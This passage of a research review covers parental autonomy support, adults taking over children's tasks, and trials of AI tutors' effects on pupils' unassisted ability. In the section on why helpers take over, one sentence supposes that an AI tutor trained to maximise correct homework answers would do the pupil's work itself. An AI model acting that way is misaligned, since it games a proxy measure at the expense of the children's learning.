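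There was much less evidence on self-regulation. Only one measure in the collection covered self-regulated study, including how pupils set goals and check their own progress. In a study of 80 children, Bernier and colleagues had observers rate mothers' autonomy support and later tested the children's executive functions. Correlations between the two ranged from 0.13 to 0.38, which fits the American and Chinese findings on early autonomy support and impulse control.

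Vasquez and colleagues also describe how each kind of parent might approach homework. A supportive parent asks how the child wants to tackle the assignment and encourages her to work in her own way, while a controlling parent tells her exactly how to do it. But the girl who added tops and bottoms was already working in her own way, and she got the wrong answer, 4/10. Her father can give her useful information by explaining, without guilt or threats, why both fractions need the same bottom number. Finishing the sum for her is a different kind of help, and experimenters have studied its effects directly.

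### Why support does not mean standing back

*Investigating Correlates of Self-Regulation in Early Childhood with a Representative Sample* (Piotrowski, Lapierre and Linebarger, 2012) found that permissive parents tended to have children with poorer self-control, which suggests that supporting autonomy involves more than leaving children to it. The study surveyed 1,141 American parents of children aged two to seven by telephone, with responses weighted to represent English-speaking families nationally. Parents described how they treated their child and how often the child interrupted, got distracted or had similar difficulties.

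Permissive parenting, in which parents let misbehaviour pass and avoid confronting the child, was linked to weaker self-regulation more strongly than anything else in the survey. Its standardised coefficient was 0.34 after adjusting for the child's age and sex, family income and several other circumstances. Punitive parenting without explanation was also linked to weaker self-regulation (0.09), and warm, involved parenting to slightly better self-regulation (0.11). Together, the three parenting measures explained about 15% of the differences in self-regulation between children, beyond what family circumstances explained.

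These figures do not show that permissiveness weakens self-control. One item on the permissiveness scale was how often the parent found it difficult to discipline the child, and a parent of a very impulsive four-year-old will answer "often" however firm she tries to be. The same adult also rated both the parenting and the child, so a tired or pessimistic parent may have rated both harshly. In the only earlier study of the question that Piotrowski and colleagues found, more permissive parents had better-regulated children. The survey is still evidence against the idea that fewer demands reliably go with more self-control.

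Some parents combine the two extremes of permissiveness and harsh punishment. The two correlated at 0.32 in the survey, which might reflect parents who ignore misbehavior all afternoon and then lose their temper at bedtime. Their children get little practice following consistent rules and little help understanding them.

The alternative to both is *behavioural control*, the usual term in this research for firm, fair rules and supervision of what a child does. It overlaps with structure, and Bradshaw and colleagues distinguish it sharply from psychological control. They argue that limits can help children develop self-regulation when parents set them in a supportive way that suits the child's age. They cite a 1984 experiment in which Koestner and colleagues gave young children the same limits on how they could do an activity, worded either as orders or as information that acknowledged the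 children's feelings. The children kept more of their interest in the activity when the wording was informative.

Rules and autonomy support therefore have different effects. The rule that homework comes before games determines when the girl starts her homework, and her father's explanation affects whether she accepts the rule. If a parent dropped the rules to be supportive, the child might miss out on the better self-regulation that was associated with rules in the study of adolescents cited by Wang and Gai.

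### Does the parenting cause the difference?

More than three-quarters of the studies that Bradshaw and colleagues combined measured parents and children only once. Correlations from such studies can be explained in at least three ways that do not involve parents affecting their children.

Shared genes could partly explain the link between controlling parenting and children's anxiety. An anxious mother who uses guilt to keep her son close may also have passed on genes that make him anxious. Following them for longer does not solve this problem, because the genes they share do not change.

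Children also influence how their parents treat them, as the American and Chinese studies of self-regulation found, and Bradshaw and colleagues expect the same for well-being. But they also cite longer studies in which changes in parenting came first. In one, increases in psychological control predicted more of a harmful kind of perfectionism a year later, which predicted more depression the year after that. This order makes it less likely that the children's depression fully explains the link between control and depression, but it does not rule out a family problem that affected the parents first and the children later.

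The third explanation is that the same adolescent reported both the parenting and the symptoms. An adolescent with depression may remember his mother's criticism and forget her encouragement, and his answers would then exaggerate the link. Tanaka and colleagues reduced this problem by also surveying mothers and by surveying everyone again four months later. Adolescents who saw their mothers as more controlling went on to report slightly more depressive symptoms than their earlier symptoms predicted (0.12). The mothers' own reports of control did not predict this difference (−0.02).

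The pattern reversed for autonomy support. When mothers reported giving more of it, their children's psychological needs were better satisfied four months later (0.13), but the children's own reports of support did not predict this (0.00). The result for mothers' reports is useful evidence for autonomy support because the mother described the parenting and the child described the outcome. The evidence on control is less encouraging, and the analysis by Bradshaw and colleagues raises the same doubt. Ratings of psychological control by children, mothers and fathers all correlated with ill-being, but ratings by outsiders, such as trained observers, did not correlate significantly. Bradshaw and colleagues suggest that outsiders miss subtle pressure. They may be right, but the link could also come from the way family members answer questions.

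Experiments can avoid these problems when measuring short-term effects. Chen and colleagues asked 657 Belgian and Chinese adolescents to imagine telling their mother that a test in an important subject had gone well, then coming home with a lower mark than usual. Each adolescent read one of three replies in which the mother asked for more study and was either supportive, used guilt, or was controlling in several ways at once. Because the adolescents were randomly assigned to the replies, neither genes nor their past behaviour can explain the difference between the groups.

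Adolescents who read the supportive reply rated the mother as less controlling (2.32, compared with 3.13 for the guilt-inducing reply and 3.31 for the generally controlling one) and expected less frustration of their needs (2.32, compared with 2.89 and 3.00). Their intended responses differed much less. The average score for defying the mother rose only from 1.89 after the supportive reply to 2.13 after the generally controlling one, and willingness to negotiate did not change. The wording of a request therefore affects how adolescents expect to feel, but their reactions to a few imagined sentences cannot show how years of such requests affect them.

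*Reactance* is the urge to win back a freedom that someone has taken away. Van Petegem, Soenens and colleagues examined it in four studies of 1,472 people aged 12 to 21 (*Rebels With a Cause?*, 2015). Those with more controlling parents tended to feel that their autonomy was frustrated, and those who felt this way tended to do the opposite of what their parents wanted. If a father threatens his daughter over her fractions worksheet, she may therefore leave it blank to regain her freedom to choose.

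The best test of longer-term effects would randomly assign parents to a course in autonomy support and follow their children for years. Such evidence is scarce. Vasquez and colleagues found too few studies that trained parents or otherwise changed their autonomy support to include them in their analysis. Tanaka and colleagues describe a course called "How to talk so kids will listen and listen so kids will talk", which teaches parents to acknowledge feelings and encourage initiative. Parenting and children's mental health improved in an evaluation by Joussemet and colleagues, but it had no comparison group, so the families might have improved anyway. The course also teaches several skills together, so even a perfect trial could not show that autonomy support alone caused the benefit.

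Pressure probably makes children feel worse at the time, since experiments with random assignment support that claim. A lasting effect on well-being is plausible, but the evidence for it is mainly correlational. The evidence for a lasting effect on what children can do without help is also correlational, and there is less of it.

### Is autonomy a Western preference?

Some cross-cultural psychologists object that this theory treats a Western ideal as a universal human need. They argue that in families that put loyalty and obedience first, parents can show care by being strict or even by making a child feel guilty, and a child who expects parents to decide may gain nothing from being offered a choice.

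Part of the disagreement comes from confusing autonomy with independence. A daughter who obeys her parents because she shares their values is still acting autonomously. The regional results from Bradshaw and colleagues are also evidence against the objection. Autonomy support correlated with well-being at 0.34 in Asia, 0.29 in Europe and 0.27 in North America, and the differences were not significant. Controlling parenting correlated with ill-being at 0.23 to 0.26 in those regions and the Middle East. Africa, South America and Oceania each had fewer than five studies, which is too few to show that the pattern is universal.

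Soenens, Vansteenkiste and Van Petegem accept part of the objection. They apply an existing principle, "universalism without uniformity", to parenting. They argue that the same parental behaviour can feel different to different children, but that behaviour a child experiences as controlling harms that child wherever the child lives. A South Korean experiment tested the first of these claims.

*The Moderating Role of Vertical Collectivism in South-Korean Adolescents' Perceptions* (Soenens, Park and colleagues, 2018) studied 137 pupils aged 16 and 17 at one school in Seoul. The pupils first rated their agreement with statements such as "Children below 18 should always obey their parents," which measured *vertical collectivism*, the belief that family and parental authority come before personal wishes. They then imagined bringing home poor marks and read their mother's reply. In two classes,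 the mother showed sympathy, asked them to study more and explained why. In two others, she made the same request in a domineering, shaming way.

On a scale from 1 to 5, pupils rated the shaming mother 3.06 for control and the supportive mother 2.28. The gap was about 1.08 points among pupils who believed least in parental authority and shrank to about 0.51 among those who believed in it most, but it was still significant. Belief in parental authority did not significantly change how far the supportive reply satisfied pupils' need for autonomy.

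The experiment was small, and the researchers assigned whole classes to each reply, so differences between the classes could have affected the results. The evidence that values mattered was also weak, because a combined test across all the ratings narrowly missed statistical significance. Pupils did not expect to behave differently depending on which reply they read. With either reply, those who believed in parental authority were more likely to say they would obey even if the request meant nothing to them.

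Chen and colleagues found a similar difference between countries in how adolescents saw guilt.

| Mother's reply | Perceived control, Belgium | Perceived control, China | Frustrated needs, Belgium | Frustrated needs, China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supportive | 2.09 | 2.55 | 2.04 | 2.60 |
| Guilt | 3.30 | 2.96 | 3.01 | 2.77 |
| Generally controlling | 3.34 | 3.29 | 2.91 | 3.09 |

Belgian adolescents found a parent's guilt-inducing reply as controlling as the harsher reply that mixed blame and pressure. Chinese adolescents rated it between the harsher reply and the supportive one, and expected it to frustrate their needs no more than the supportive reply would. But in both countries, adolescents who felt more controlled also expected their needs to suffer more, and the link was about equally strong. The critics are therefore right that the same words from a parent can have different effects,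 and the theory's defenders have evidence that feeling controlled is unpleasant in both countries.

The reaction to that feeling may be harder to see in some families. Among the Chinese adolescents, frustrated needs were linked to more defiance, but also to more obedience and less willingness to negotiate. Among the Belgians, they were linked to defiance but not to obedience. *Maternal and paternal psychological control and adolescents' negative adjustment* reports consistent findings from 14-year-olds in the United States. Psychological control was linked to anger, conduct problems and drug use among European Americans but not among Chinese Americans, yet its links with depression and anxiety were similar in both groups. A parent, teacher or tutoring program that mistakes obedience for agreement would overlook some of the children whom pressure affects most.

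Children may not feel supported when parents offer them freedom, even sincerely. Soenens, Vansteenkiste and Van Petegem describe a study in Ghana in which children took "allowing me to do things my own way" as a sign of neglect. The same children felt supported when parents exchanged opinions with them and acknowledged their point of view, and this was associated with better motivation. Taking the child's view seriously may therefore be a safer form of support across cultures than offering more options.

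It also matters who makes the choice. In an experiment by Iyengar and Lepper, white American primary-school children were more interested in a task and did better at it when they made choices themselves than when their mothers chose for them. Asian American children did not benefit in this way from choosing for themselves, perhaps because a decision by their mother did not feel like a loss of freedom. When a stranger made the choices, children in both groups lost interest and did worse. Studies in more natural settings have not found the same difference between the groups. An AI tutor that picks a child's tasks has no family tie that would make its choices feel like the child's own, but the experiment did not test choices made by a machine.

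## What happens when a helper takes over

A father who writes 11/12 on his daughter's worksheet may be warm, patient and short of time. He has taken over her work without using guilt or threats, so research on controlling parents does not settle whether he harms her. Psychologists have separately studied the effects of taking over, mostly with young children and tasks involving puzzles, toys and clothes rather than fractions.

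### Two solved puzzles and an impossible box

In *Children Persist Less When Adults Take Over* (2021), Leonard, Martinez and colleagues directly tested the effect of adults taking over. They first watched 34 children with their parents and found that children whose parents took over more were less persistent. The amount of spoken instruction parents gave was not reliably linked to persistence. But a study of 34 families has a good chance of detecting only correlations of about 0.46 or stronger, so spoken instruction may still have a modest effect. Low persistence may also cause parents to take over more, since a child who gives up easily leaves more half-finished puzzles for a parent to complete.

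The researchers then ran an experiment with three groups of 30 children. An adult solved two puzzles for the children in one group, taught those in another how to solve them, and did neither for the third. Every child then received a box that was impossible to solve, and the researchers measured how long the child kept trying. Children gave up sooner if the adult had solved their puzzles. Because the researchers assigned children to the groups at random, the takeover probably caused the difference.

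The children who had lessons did not keep trying longer than those who had no help. The experiment is therefore evidence that taking over lowers persistence, but not that teaching raises it. It could have missed a modest benefit from teaching, because with 30 children per group it could reliably detect only differences of about three-quarters of a standard deviation or more.

Leonard and colleagues also tried presenting the takeover to children differently, and the children still gave up early. If that result holds, a father who finishes his child's sum cannot undo the effect by describing what he did more tactfully.

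The children tried the box only minutes after the puzzles. A child who gave up early may have been as persistent as usual a few hours later, but the experiment did not follow anyone for that long. Giving up on an impossible box is also sensible at some point. The result matters if the same child would give up early on a sum she could have solved. That is likely, but an impossible box could not test it.

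### Directing a child who is already working

Many helpers never finish the task for a child but keep making corrections and suggestions while the child works. Obradović, Sulik and Shaffer, in *Learning to let go* (2021), measured this in 102 pairs of parents and kindergarten-age children. The pairs played, tidied toys, learned a new game and discussed a problem. According to Stanford News' *Stanford-led study highlights the importance of letting kids take the lead*, the researchers used video to code the parent's and child's behavior separately, second by second. In a 25-minute activity, a mother might follow her son's lead for 13 seconds, withdraw for 5 and then direct him for 35.

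The researchers picked out the moments when a child was working independently or leading the activity. They compared the time the parent spent directing the child in those moments with the time spent following the child's lead, and called a high ratio of directing to following *over-engagement*. Directing included well-meant instructions, corrections, suggestions and questions, but not harsh or manipulative behaviour.

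Children with over-engaged parents regulated themselves less well during the visit. They also did worse on tests of executive functions in emotionally charged situations, such as waiting for a reward. These links held after the researchers accounted for the child's age, the parent's education, family income and general ratings of the parenting. Over-engagement was unrelated to observers' ratings of the parent's sensitivity, so a mother can read her son's feelings well and still interrupt him too often.

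Directing a passive child was not linked to the child's self-regulation. Obradović concludes that parents do no harm by stepping in when a child is not actively on task, and she recommends guidance for a child who is breaking rules or working half-heartedly. So a father can point to the next sum with less worry when his daughter is staring out of the window than when she is busy writing.

A single laboratory visit cannot show whether the parents' direction or the children's poor self-control came first. If children with poor self-control simply drew more direction from their parents, the link should also have appeared in passive moments. But parents of such children may have learned to watch them closely even when they are working well, and Wang and Gai found that children's self-control predicted how parents later treated them.

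In a longer study, Perry, Dollar and colleagues (2018) followed 422 toddlers for eight years. Children whose parents were more overcontrolling when they were 2 regulated their emotions and behaviour less well at 5, and children who regulated their emotions better at 5 had fewer emotional problems later. In Neuroscience News' *Helicopter Parenting May Negatively Affect Emotional Well-Being and Behavior of Children*, Perry says the parents told their children what to play with, how to play with it and how to clean up afterwards, and some were too strict or demanding. She says some children became defiant, while others seemed apathetic or frustrated.

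The timing makes it less likely that problems at 5 caused the parenting at 2, but a difficult temperament at 2 or shared genes could still explain the link. The measure also combines constant direction with strictness, so how much each contributes is unclear. Among these studies, only the one with the puzzles and the box used random assignment to test whether taking over affects persistence, and it covered minutes rather than years.

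### How teaching can narrow exploration

Teaching leaves the work to the child, but it can still reduce what she does on her own. In *The Double-edged Sword of Pedagogy* (2011), Bonawitz, Shafto and colleagues gave 85 preschoolers a toy made of coloured pipes with four hidden functions. One tube squeaked when pulled, another lit up, a pad played notes and a pair of tubes held a mirror. The children were in groups that differed only in what an adult did before leaving the child to play.

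| What the adult did | Seconds of play | Kinds of action tried | Share of play spent on the squeaker | Other functions found, out of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taught the child that the toy squeaks | 119 | 4.00 | 68% | 0.72 |
| Did the same, then broke off to attend to something else | 180 | 5.30 | 53% | 1.30 |
| Made it squeak as if by accident | 133 | 5.90 | 38% | 1.20 |
| Only showed the toy | 206 | 6.15 | – | 1.15 |

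The taught children learned about the squeaker but tried fewer other things. They tried fewer kinds of action even in the first minute, so the difference wasn't simply that they got bored sooner.

Bonawitz and colleagues argue that the children were reasoning well. Their model uses Bayes' theorem, a rule for revising a belief in the light of evidence:

P(h | d) ∝ P(d | h) × P(h)

Here h is a possible account of the toy, d is what the child saw, and ∝ means "is proportional to". P(h) is how strongly the child believed the account beforehand. P(d | h) is how likely she was to see what she saw if the account is true, which depends on who chose the evidence.

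Suppose a girl thinks it equally likely that the toy only squeaks or that it squeaks and lights up. She also thinks a helpful teacher who knew about the light would have only a 1 in 10 chance of leaving it out. If the teacher shows her only the squeak, her belief that the toy only squeaks rises from 50% to 91% (1 divided by 1.1). If an adult finds the squeak by accident, her belief stays at 50%, because the accident is no evidence about the light.

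A second experiment, with 64 preschoolers, tested whether children consider whom a lesson is for. Children who overheard an adult teaching another child found an average of 0.75 of the other three functions, close to the 0.50 for children taught directly. Those who overheard the same lesson given to their own parent found 1.31. Children seem to have assumed that another child knew about as much as they did, so a lesson for that child was complete for them too. Bonawitz and colleagues acknowledge that the children may instead have paid less attention when the lesson was for a parent.

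How much a child misses by being taught depends on how much the teacher leaves out. The researchers deliberately showed only one of a toy's four functions. If they had shown all four, there would have been little left to discover. A father can show his daughter nearly everything she needs to add fractions, but if he tells her what a poem means, she may think his reading is the only one.

Later work suggests that it matters whether teaching comes before or after a child's own discovery. Zsoldos and Király (2025), in *Pedagogy Does Not Necessarily Constrain Exploration*, gave 148 Hungarian preschoolers a similar toy. Some watched an adult demonstrate a function and heard "This is how this toy can be played with!" Others heard the same sentence after finding a function themselves. The children who watched the demonstration then tried an average of 4.4 kinds of action, while those who had found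 a function first tried 5.8. Without the sentence, children averaged about 6 whether an adult had demonstrated the function or they had found it themselves. Only the children who got both the demonstration and the sentence explored significantly less than children who simply played.

The advantage of letting a child go first is less certain than these averages suggest. The difference in how many other functions children discovered was not statistically significant after the researchers corrected for making two comparisons. In another analysis, the sentence reduced the variety of children's actions no matter who had made the discovery. The researchers also replaced ten children in the sample who would not or could not find a function on their own. A child who has no idea where to start may need the demonstration.

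A teacher's wording can also leave children room to explore. *A Diverse and Flexible Teaching Toolkit* describes work by Clegg and Legare in which children were more likely to copy pointless steps when an adult introduced them with "this is how we do it" than with "this is how she always does it". By the same reasoning, a daughter may be more willing to look for another method if her father says "here's one way to find the bottom number" than if he says "here's how it's done", though none of these experiments tested this with fractions.

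### Why helpers take over

Leonard and Shachnai give two reasons parents do things their children could do themselves. Parents underestimate what their children can do, and they undervalue the chance to learn.

In *Parents underestimate young children's abilities which may undermine their parenting practices* (2025), Shachnai, Belluck and Leonard asked 100 American parents of four- and five-year-olds how much of various tasks their child could complete alone. Two of the tasks, putting on hockey gear and solving block puzzles, were new to the children. With only spoken guidance, other children of that age had completed 99% of the steps in putting on the gear and all of the puzzle. Across these and more familiar tasks, parents' estimates were about 20 percentage points too low. Parents also expected a child to take 5.5 minutes to put on the hockey gear, but it took 2.8.

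In a follow-up, 30 parents made predictions and then watched their own child do both tasks. They underestimated their children again, though the children of parents who expected less were in fact slower at the tasks. The parents had correctly predicted that their child would struggle, but not that the child would get through it. Afterwards, 40% mentioned that their child was more competent than they had realised, and 37% said they meant to allow more independence. Parents can thus find out what a child can do just by holding back for three minutes.

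Parents who rated their child's ability lower took over more. The correlation was −0.52 among 60 parents helping with dressing and −0.28 among 49 helping with puzzles. But the parents rated their children after the task, so a mother who had just fastened every strap may have concluded from doing so that her son needed the help. Shachnai and colleagues also chose tasks that nearly every child could finish, so parents had little room to overestimate their child's ability. With harder work such as fractions, some parents may expect too much.

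Parents usually take over practical tasks more than academic ones. In an experiment reported in *Pointing Out Learning Opportunities Reduces Overparenting* (Shachnai, Asaba, Hu and Leonard, 2025), researchers told parents that getting dressed was a chance for their child to learn, and taking over fell by nearly half. The message changed what parents thought the activity was for, without giving them any new skill in helping.

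Other people can push a helper to take over, even when the child has refused help. In one scene from *Tripartite interaction among teachers, parents and young children in Chinese parent–child program*, a boy is pressing paper clay flat to make a pizza. His mother offers to help, he says no, and she tells him to press it himself. The teacher then says he needs his mother's help because the pizza is too small to eat. He stops, his mother reaches in, and he watches in silence. The teacher later explained that the class would run out of time if parents did not help.

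This mother had been willing to wait, and might well have done so if the teacher had wanted the children to learn to flatten clay instead of wanting a table of flat pizzas. One scene proves little, but it fits the dressing experiment. Helpers who are responsible for a finished product have a reason to make it themselves. A fairly direct inference is that the same holds for an AI tutor trained to maximise the number of correct homework answers.

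Finished work can also mislead other children. Wang, Shachnai and Leonard, in *Hidden costs of overparenting* (2025), showed 32 children aged 6 to 8 an unusually good drawing and said that a child their age had provided it. When asked how it got so good, 26 credited only the child's talent, practice or choices, although two-thirds of the 32 believed that their friends sometimes got too much help from parents.

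The researchers then gave 50 children a set of puzzles, told each child that they had solved 3 out of 10, and said that three other children had solved 7, 8 and 9. Children who heard that the others had worked alone gave their own ability a median rating of 3 out of 6. The median was 4 among those who heard that parents had solved many of the puzzles. The same may apply to help from AI, because a pupil who does not know that a chatbot wrote a classmate's essay has the same reason to feel slow as the children who heard that the others had worked alone. The experiment did not test help from machines, and it measured only how the children felt just after hearing the scores.

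### Would a machine have the same effect?

The experiments on taking over used only human helpers. Whether the results apply to an AI tutor depends on why taking over makes children give up, and Leonard and colleagues' experiment is consistent with several explanations.

Lost practice is the explanation that carries over most easily from human helpers to AI, because the girl gets no practice from copying an answer, whether a person or an AI wrote it. The exam results in the high-school mathematics trial are consistent with this. But lost practice is a poor explanation for the impossible box results. Two puzzles are very little practice, the box was a different task, and children who had been taught the puzzles did no better on the box than children who had no help.

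A child may instead take a takeover as a sign that she is incapable. When her father reaches for the pencil, she can reasonably suspect that he has watched her work and decided she will not manage. A chatbot that gives the answer to anyone who asks has not judged her ability. The preschoolers who overheard a lesson took account of whom it was for, so a 12-year-old could probably work out that an answer available to everybody is little evidence about her. A tutor that adapts to each pupil might be more discouraging. If it switches to easier problems after three mistakes, she may conclude that she is doing badly, just as she would from her father's sigh. The points about the chatbot and the adaptive tutor are both inferences.

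Experiments with robots show that children can defer to a machine over what they see for themselves. In *Children conform, adults resist* (2018), Vollmer, Read and colleagues had participants do the easy task of matching lines by length alongside people or robots that gave wrong answers. Adults were influenced by the people but resisted the robots, while children aged 7 to 9 conformed to the robots. Smithsonian Magazine's *Children Are Susceptible to Robot Peer Pressure, Study Suggests* reports that 43 children took part, that some repeated a robot's wrong answer word for word, and that they doubted themselves and looked to the robots for guidance.

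This makes it harder to argue that a machine cannot affect a child's confidence. But the robots were small humanoids in the room with the child, and a chatbot on a phone may exert less pressure than a group of them. The robots also gave opinions about lines without doing anything for the child. A child may copy a robot because it seems clever, because disagreeing feels awkward or because she thinks she has misunderstood the game. None of these reasons means that she would try less hard at the next task.

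Children should also explore less after a machine shows them something if they regard it as a knowledgeable teacher that chooses what to show them. In Bonawitz and colleagues' model, children who see a teacher this way take the lack of further demonstrations as evidence that there are no other functions to find. A child who thinks a chatbot knows everything would then have good reason to stop looking after its first answer, while one who has often caught it making mistakes would have less reason to stop. This too is an inference, since the experiments used human teachers and children under seven.

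Perhaps the children gave up on the box because they expected help. An adult had solved two puzzles for them, so they may have thought it sensible to wait for her to solve the box too. An AI tutor could create a stronger expectation of help, because it is available at any hour and can be asked any number of times. This expectation should matter less when a child knows that the tutor is absent, as in an exam. A pupil who gives up at home with the tutor open on her screen might therefore work hard in a classroom without it, but if she has also missed out on practice, hard work may not be enough.

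Finally, a takeover may make the task feel as if it belongs to somebody else. The boy with the clay was making his own pizza until his mother took over. This would fit Iyengar and Lepper's finding that children lost interest when a stranger chose for them. The comparison with AI is weaker here, because a child usually asks a chatbot for the answer, whereas the adult with the puzzles stepped in without being asked. Asking may preserve some sense of being in charge. Software that completes a child's sentence before she has finished thinking of it is more like the adult who stepped in.

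Researchers could separate most of these explanations by repeating the puzzles and the box with a tablet as the helper. If children gave up early only when the tablet stayed within reach, they were probably waiting for it to take over. If they gave up early only when it had solved the puzzles without being asked, a loss of ownership would better explain the result. And if they gave up early only after hearing that it had watched them and decided to help, they had probably taken the help as a judgment of their ability.

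## What AI tutors do to children's own ability

A practice score measures what a pupil and her AI tutor produce together. It would rise just as much if the tutor gave her every answer, so it cannot show what she has learned.

### Measuring ability without the tutor

A single unassisted score doesn't settle the matter either. A girl who gets 7 out of 10 in next week's test might have got 5 if she had never used the tutor, or 9. Researchers therefore need a control group of similar pupils who practised in some other way:

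effect on ability = average unassisted score of the AI group − average unassisted score of the control group

When a study randomly assigns children to large groups, the tutor probably caused any difference between the groups. The result still depends on what the control group did, since children can learn more from a tutor than from an hour of unrelated videos, but less than from a good teacher. It also depends on when the study tests them, because a pupil can remember a method for ten minutes and forget it within days.

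Practice scores and ability can even move in opposite directions. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (Fan, 2026) draws on older research in which practice that felt hard, such as recalling a method from memory or correcting one's own mistakes, often produced more lasting learning than practice that went smoothly. A tutor that does the recalling and correcting for a pupil can therefore improve her worksheet but leave her less able than her classmates.

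### Two versions of GPT-4 in a Turkish high school

This happened in a high-school mathematics trial reported in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024). Nearly a thousand pupils in grades 9 to 11, aged roughly 14 to 17, took part in four 90-minute sessions in the autumn of 2023. In each session, a teacher went over a topic at the board, the pupils practised, and then they sat an exam without books or laptops. Every exam problem closely resembled a practice problem.

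The researchers varied only how each class practiced. Some classes used their books and notes, while others had GPT Base, a chat window much like ChatGPT that ran on OpenAI's GPT-4 model. The rest had GPT Tutor, which used the same model with instructions to give hints and never the full solution. Teachers had also supplied GPT Tutor with the correct solutions and a list of common mistakes.

The table shows the average scores, on a scale from 0 to 1, calculated from the figures in an earlier version of the paper, *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*.

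| Practice with | Practice score | Exam score without help | Effect on ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Books and notes | 0.284 | 0.321 | – |
| GPT Base | 0.421 | 0.267 | −0.054 |
| GPT Tutor | 0.645 | 0.317 | −0.004 |

The chatbot GPT Base raised practice scores by 48% but lowered exam scores by 17% (a drop of 0.054 from a baseline of 0.321). It would have looked successful from the practice scores alone.

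GPT Tutor raised practice scores by 127% but had no detectable effect on exam scores. The margin of error leaves room for anything from a loss of about 9% to a gain of about 7% on the exam. For GPT Base, the range is a loss of 3% to 30%, so it is fairly well established that it did harm, though how much is uncertain.

Bastani and colleagues conclude that pupils used GPT Base as a crutch. The message pupils sent most often was a request for the answer, and they copied its arithmetic mistakes, which pupils of that age can normally catch. Because GPT Base answered the practice problems correctly only about half the time, the researchers also checked whether it had taught pupils wrong methods. On the problems where it most often reasoned badly, pupils did worse during practice, but they lost no more than usual on the matching exam problems.

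How far this result still applies depends on what caused the loss, because GPT-4 dates from 2023 and the models of late 2026 make far fewer mistakes in school mathematics. Better models would have largely removed a loss caused by wrong answers. But the evidence suggests that copying caused it, and a more accurate model gives pupils even more reason to copy.

The pupils misjudged how much they had learned. Those with GPT Base did not think they had learned less than their classmates, and those with GPT Tutor thought they had done significantly better in the exam when they had not. So a child's own opinion is weak evidence of whether an AI tutor helps her.

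The exam immediately followed the practice, and the sessions covered only about 15% of one semester's mathematics, so the trial cannot show whether a pupil who relies on a chatbot for a year falls further behind or learns to use it better.

### Newer trials with schoolchildren

Later school trials of AI have had more favourable results. Google's *Teaching with Gemini* (2026) reports a trial with 1,763 pupils aged 13 or older in 48 mathematics classes in Sierra Leone. For eight weeks in late 2025, half the classes spent about half their lessons with Guided Learning, a mode of Google's Gemini chatbot that mostly asks questions. At the end, pupils in those classes scored 0.26 standard deviations higher than pupils in the other classes. A gain of this size would move an average pupil from the 50th percentile to about the 60th.

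The margin of error runs from 0.03 to 0.49, so the true gain could be tiny. Google was testing its own product, though it hired an outside company to write and run the tests. The pupils also worked in pairs on material their teacher had prepared, and the teacher led a discussion afterwards. Some of the gain may have come from that way of teaching rather than from Gemini.

Stronger pupils benefited more. Google estimates that a pupil who began one standard deviation above the average gained about 0.45, while one who began one standard deviation below it gained only about 0.06. If that holds elsewhere, this tutor is least effective for weaker pupils, who most need the help.

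In Britain, *Evaluating AI Tutoring at the Speed of Innovation* (2026) compared an AI platform called Medly with pupils' usual revision for GCSE science exams, which they take at about 16. The Medly group scored 2.6 marks (about 0.33 SD) higher on the final test. But only 644 of the 929 pupils who took the first test also took the final one, and the dropout rate was higher in the control group (33%) than in the Medly group (28%). If the pupils who left differed in ability or effort, this could have made Medly's benefit look larger or smaller than it was.

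*Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (Contractor and Reyes, 2026) combined 14 randomised trials in which students took tests without AI, and found an average gain of 0.19 SD, with a margin of error from 0.08 to 0.29. But nine of the trials studied university students or trainee doctors. The five with schoolchildren are the Turkish and Sierra Leonean trials and three others, by Kazemitabaar and colleagues, Dai and colleagues, and De Simone and colleagues.

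| Trial | Pupils | What the AI group had | Effect on ability, in SD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bastani and colleagues | 839 in Turkey, grades 9–11 | A chatbot during mathematics practice | −0.19 (GPT Base), −0.01 (GPT Tutor) |
| Kazemitabaar and colleagues | 69 beginners at programming, aged 10–17 | An AI system that writes code | −0.05 at once, 0.41 a week later |
| Dai and colleagues | 349 in China, grade 10 | AI hints and feedback on physics homework | 0.03 to 0.21, none significant |
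| De Simone and colleagues | 759 in Nigerian secondary schools | Teacher-guided English sessions with a chatbot | 0.24 in English skills, 0.21 in the regular school exam |
| Google | 1,763 in Sierra Leone, aged 13 or older | Teacher-led mathematics lessons with Gemini | 0.26 |

The programming trial shows that assisted work can reveal little about children's own ability. While the young learners had the AI system, they outperformed the control group by 1.67 SD, a very large difference. On a test without it immediately afterwards, the difference had disappeared. A week later they had an advantage, but it was only marginally significant and the group was small.

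The clearest gains came where teachers ran the sessions, and the one clear loss came where a chatbot gave pupils answers when they asked. The teachers may not explain this difference, because the trials also differed in country, subject, length and what the control group got from ordinary lessons. Qualified teachers are scarce in Sierra Leone, particularly in rural areas, so a chatbot may have helped more there than it would in a well-staffed school. The Turkish trial is better evidence that design matters, because it assigned classes in one school to two versions of the same chatbot.

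### What pupils do when nobody is watching

Most children use AI at home, where they choose the tool and nobody tells them how to use it. *The Generative AI Learning Penalty* (Strömberg, Lei and Wu, 2026) studied 26,811 pupils in grades 7 to 12, aged roughly 12 to 18, in one Chinese county. By June 2025, about 80% of them said they used AI. The local education authority recorded homework and exams on digital platforms, so the researchers could follow each pupil's results for up to three school years.

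Nobody assigned these pupils to use AI, so comparing the scores of users and non-users at one point in time could mislead. The researchers compared changes instead:

estimated effect = change in users' scores after they started − change in non-users' scores over the same months

This removes any fixed difference between the groups, as long as both would have changed by the same amount without AI. Six months after pupils started using AI, their homework scores had risen by 18%, and their average time per assignment had fallen from 64 minutes to about 45. But their scores in monthly closed-book exams had fallen by 20%. Entrance exam scores fell more slowly, but after two years the estimated losses were 24% for high school and 18% for college. Younger pupils lost more than older ones.

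Before they started using AI, the users' scores had followed almost the same path as everyone else's. Something else might still have changed when they started, such as their interest in school. But only five pupils who were not using AI had their exam scores fall by more than 20% in six months, so such changes must rarely do that much damage.

The size of the loss is harder to believe than its direction, because 1.4 SD is about seven times the loss with GPT Base in Turkey. Strömberg and colleagues point out that averaging each pupil's scores across subjects narrows the spread of scores, which makes the loss larger when measured in SDs, and that the usual measure would give about half that figure. That would still be more than three times the Turkish loss. Pupils also reported from memory when they had started using AI, although teachers had asked them to check the registration dates in their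 apps.

About four-fifths of the users seem to have had AI do their homework. They finished it much faster than even the fastest pupils without AI, got high marks for it and then did badly in exams. Users who spent as long on their homework as non-users did about as well in exams. Their earlier results had also been similar, so they were not simply better pupils. They may have been more conscientious, though, which earlier marks would only partly reflect.

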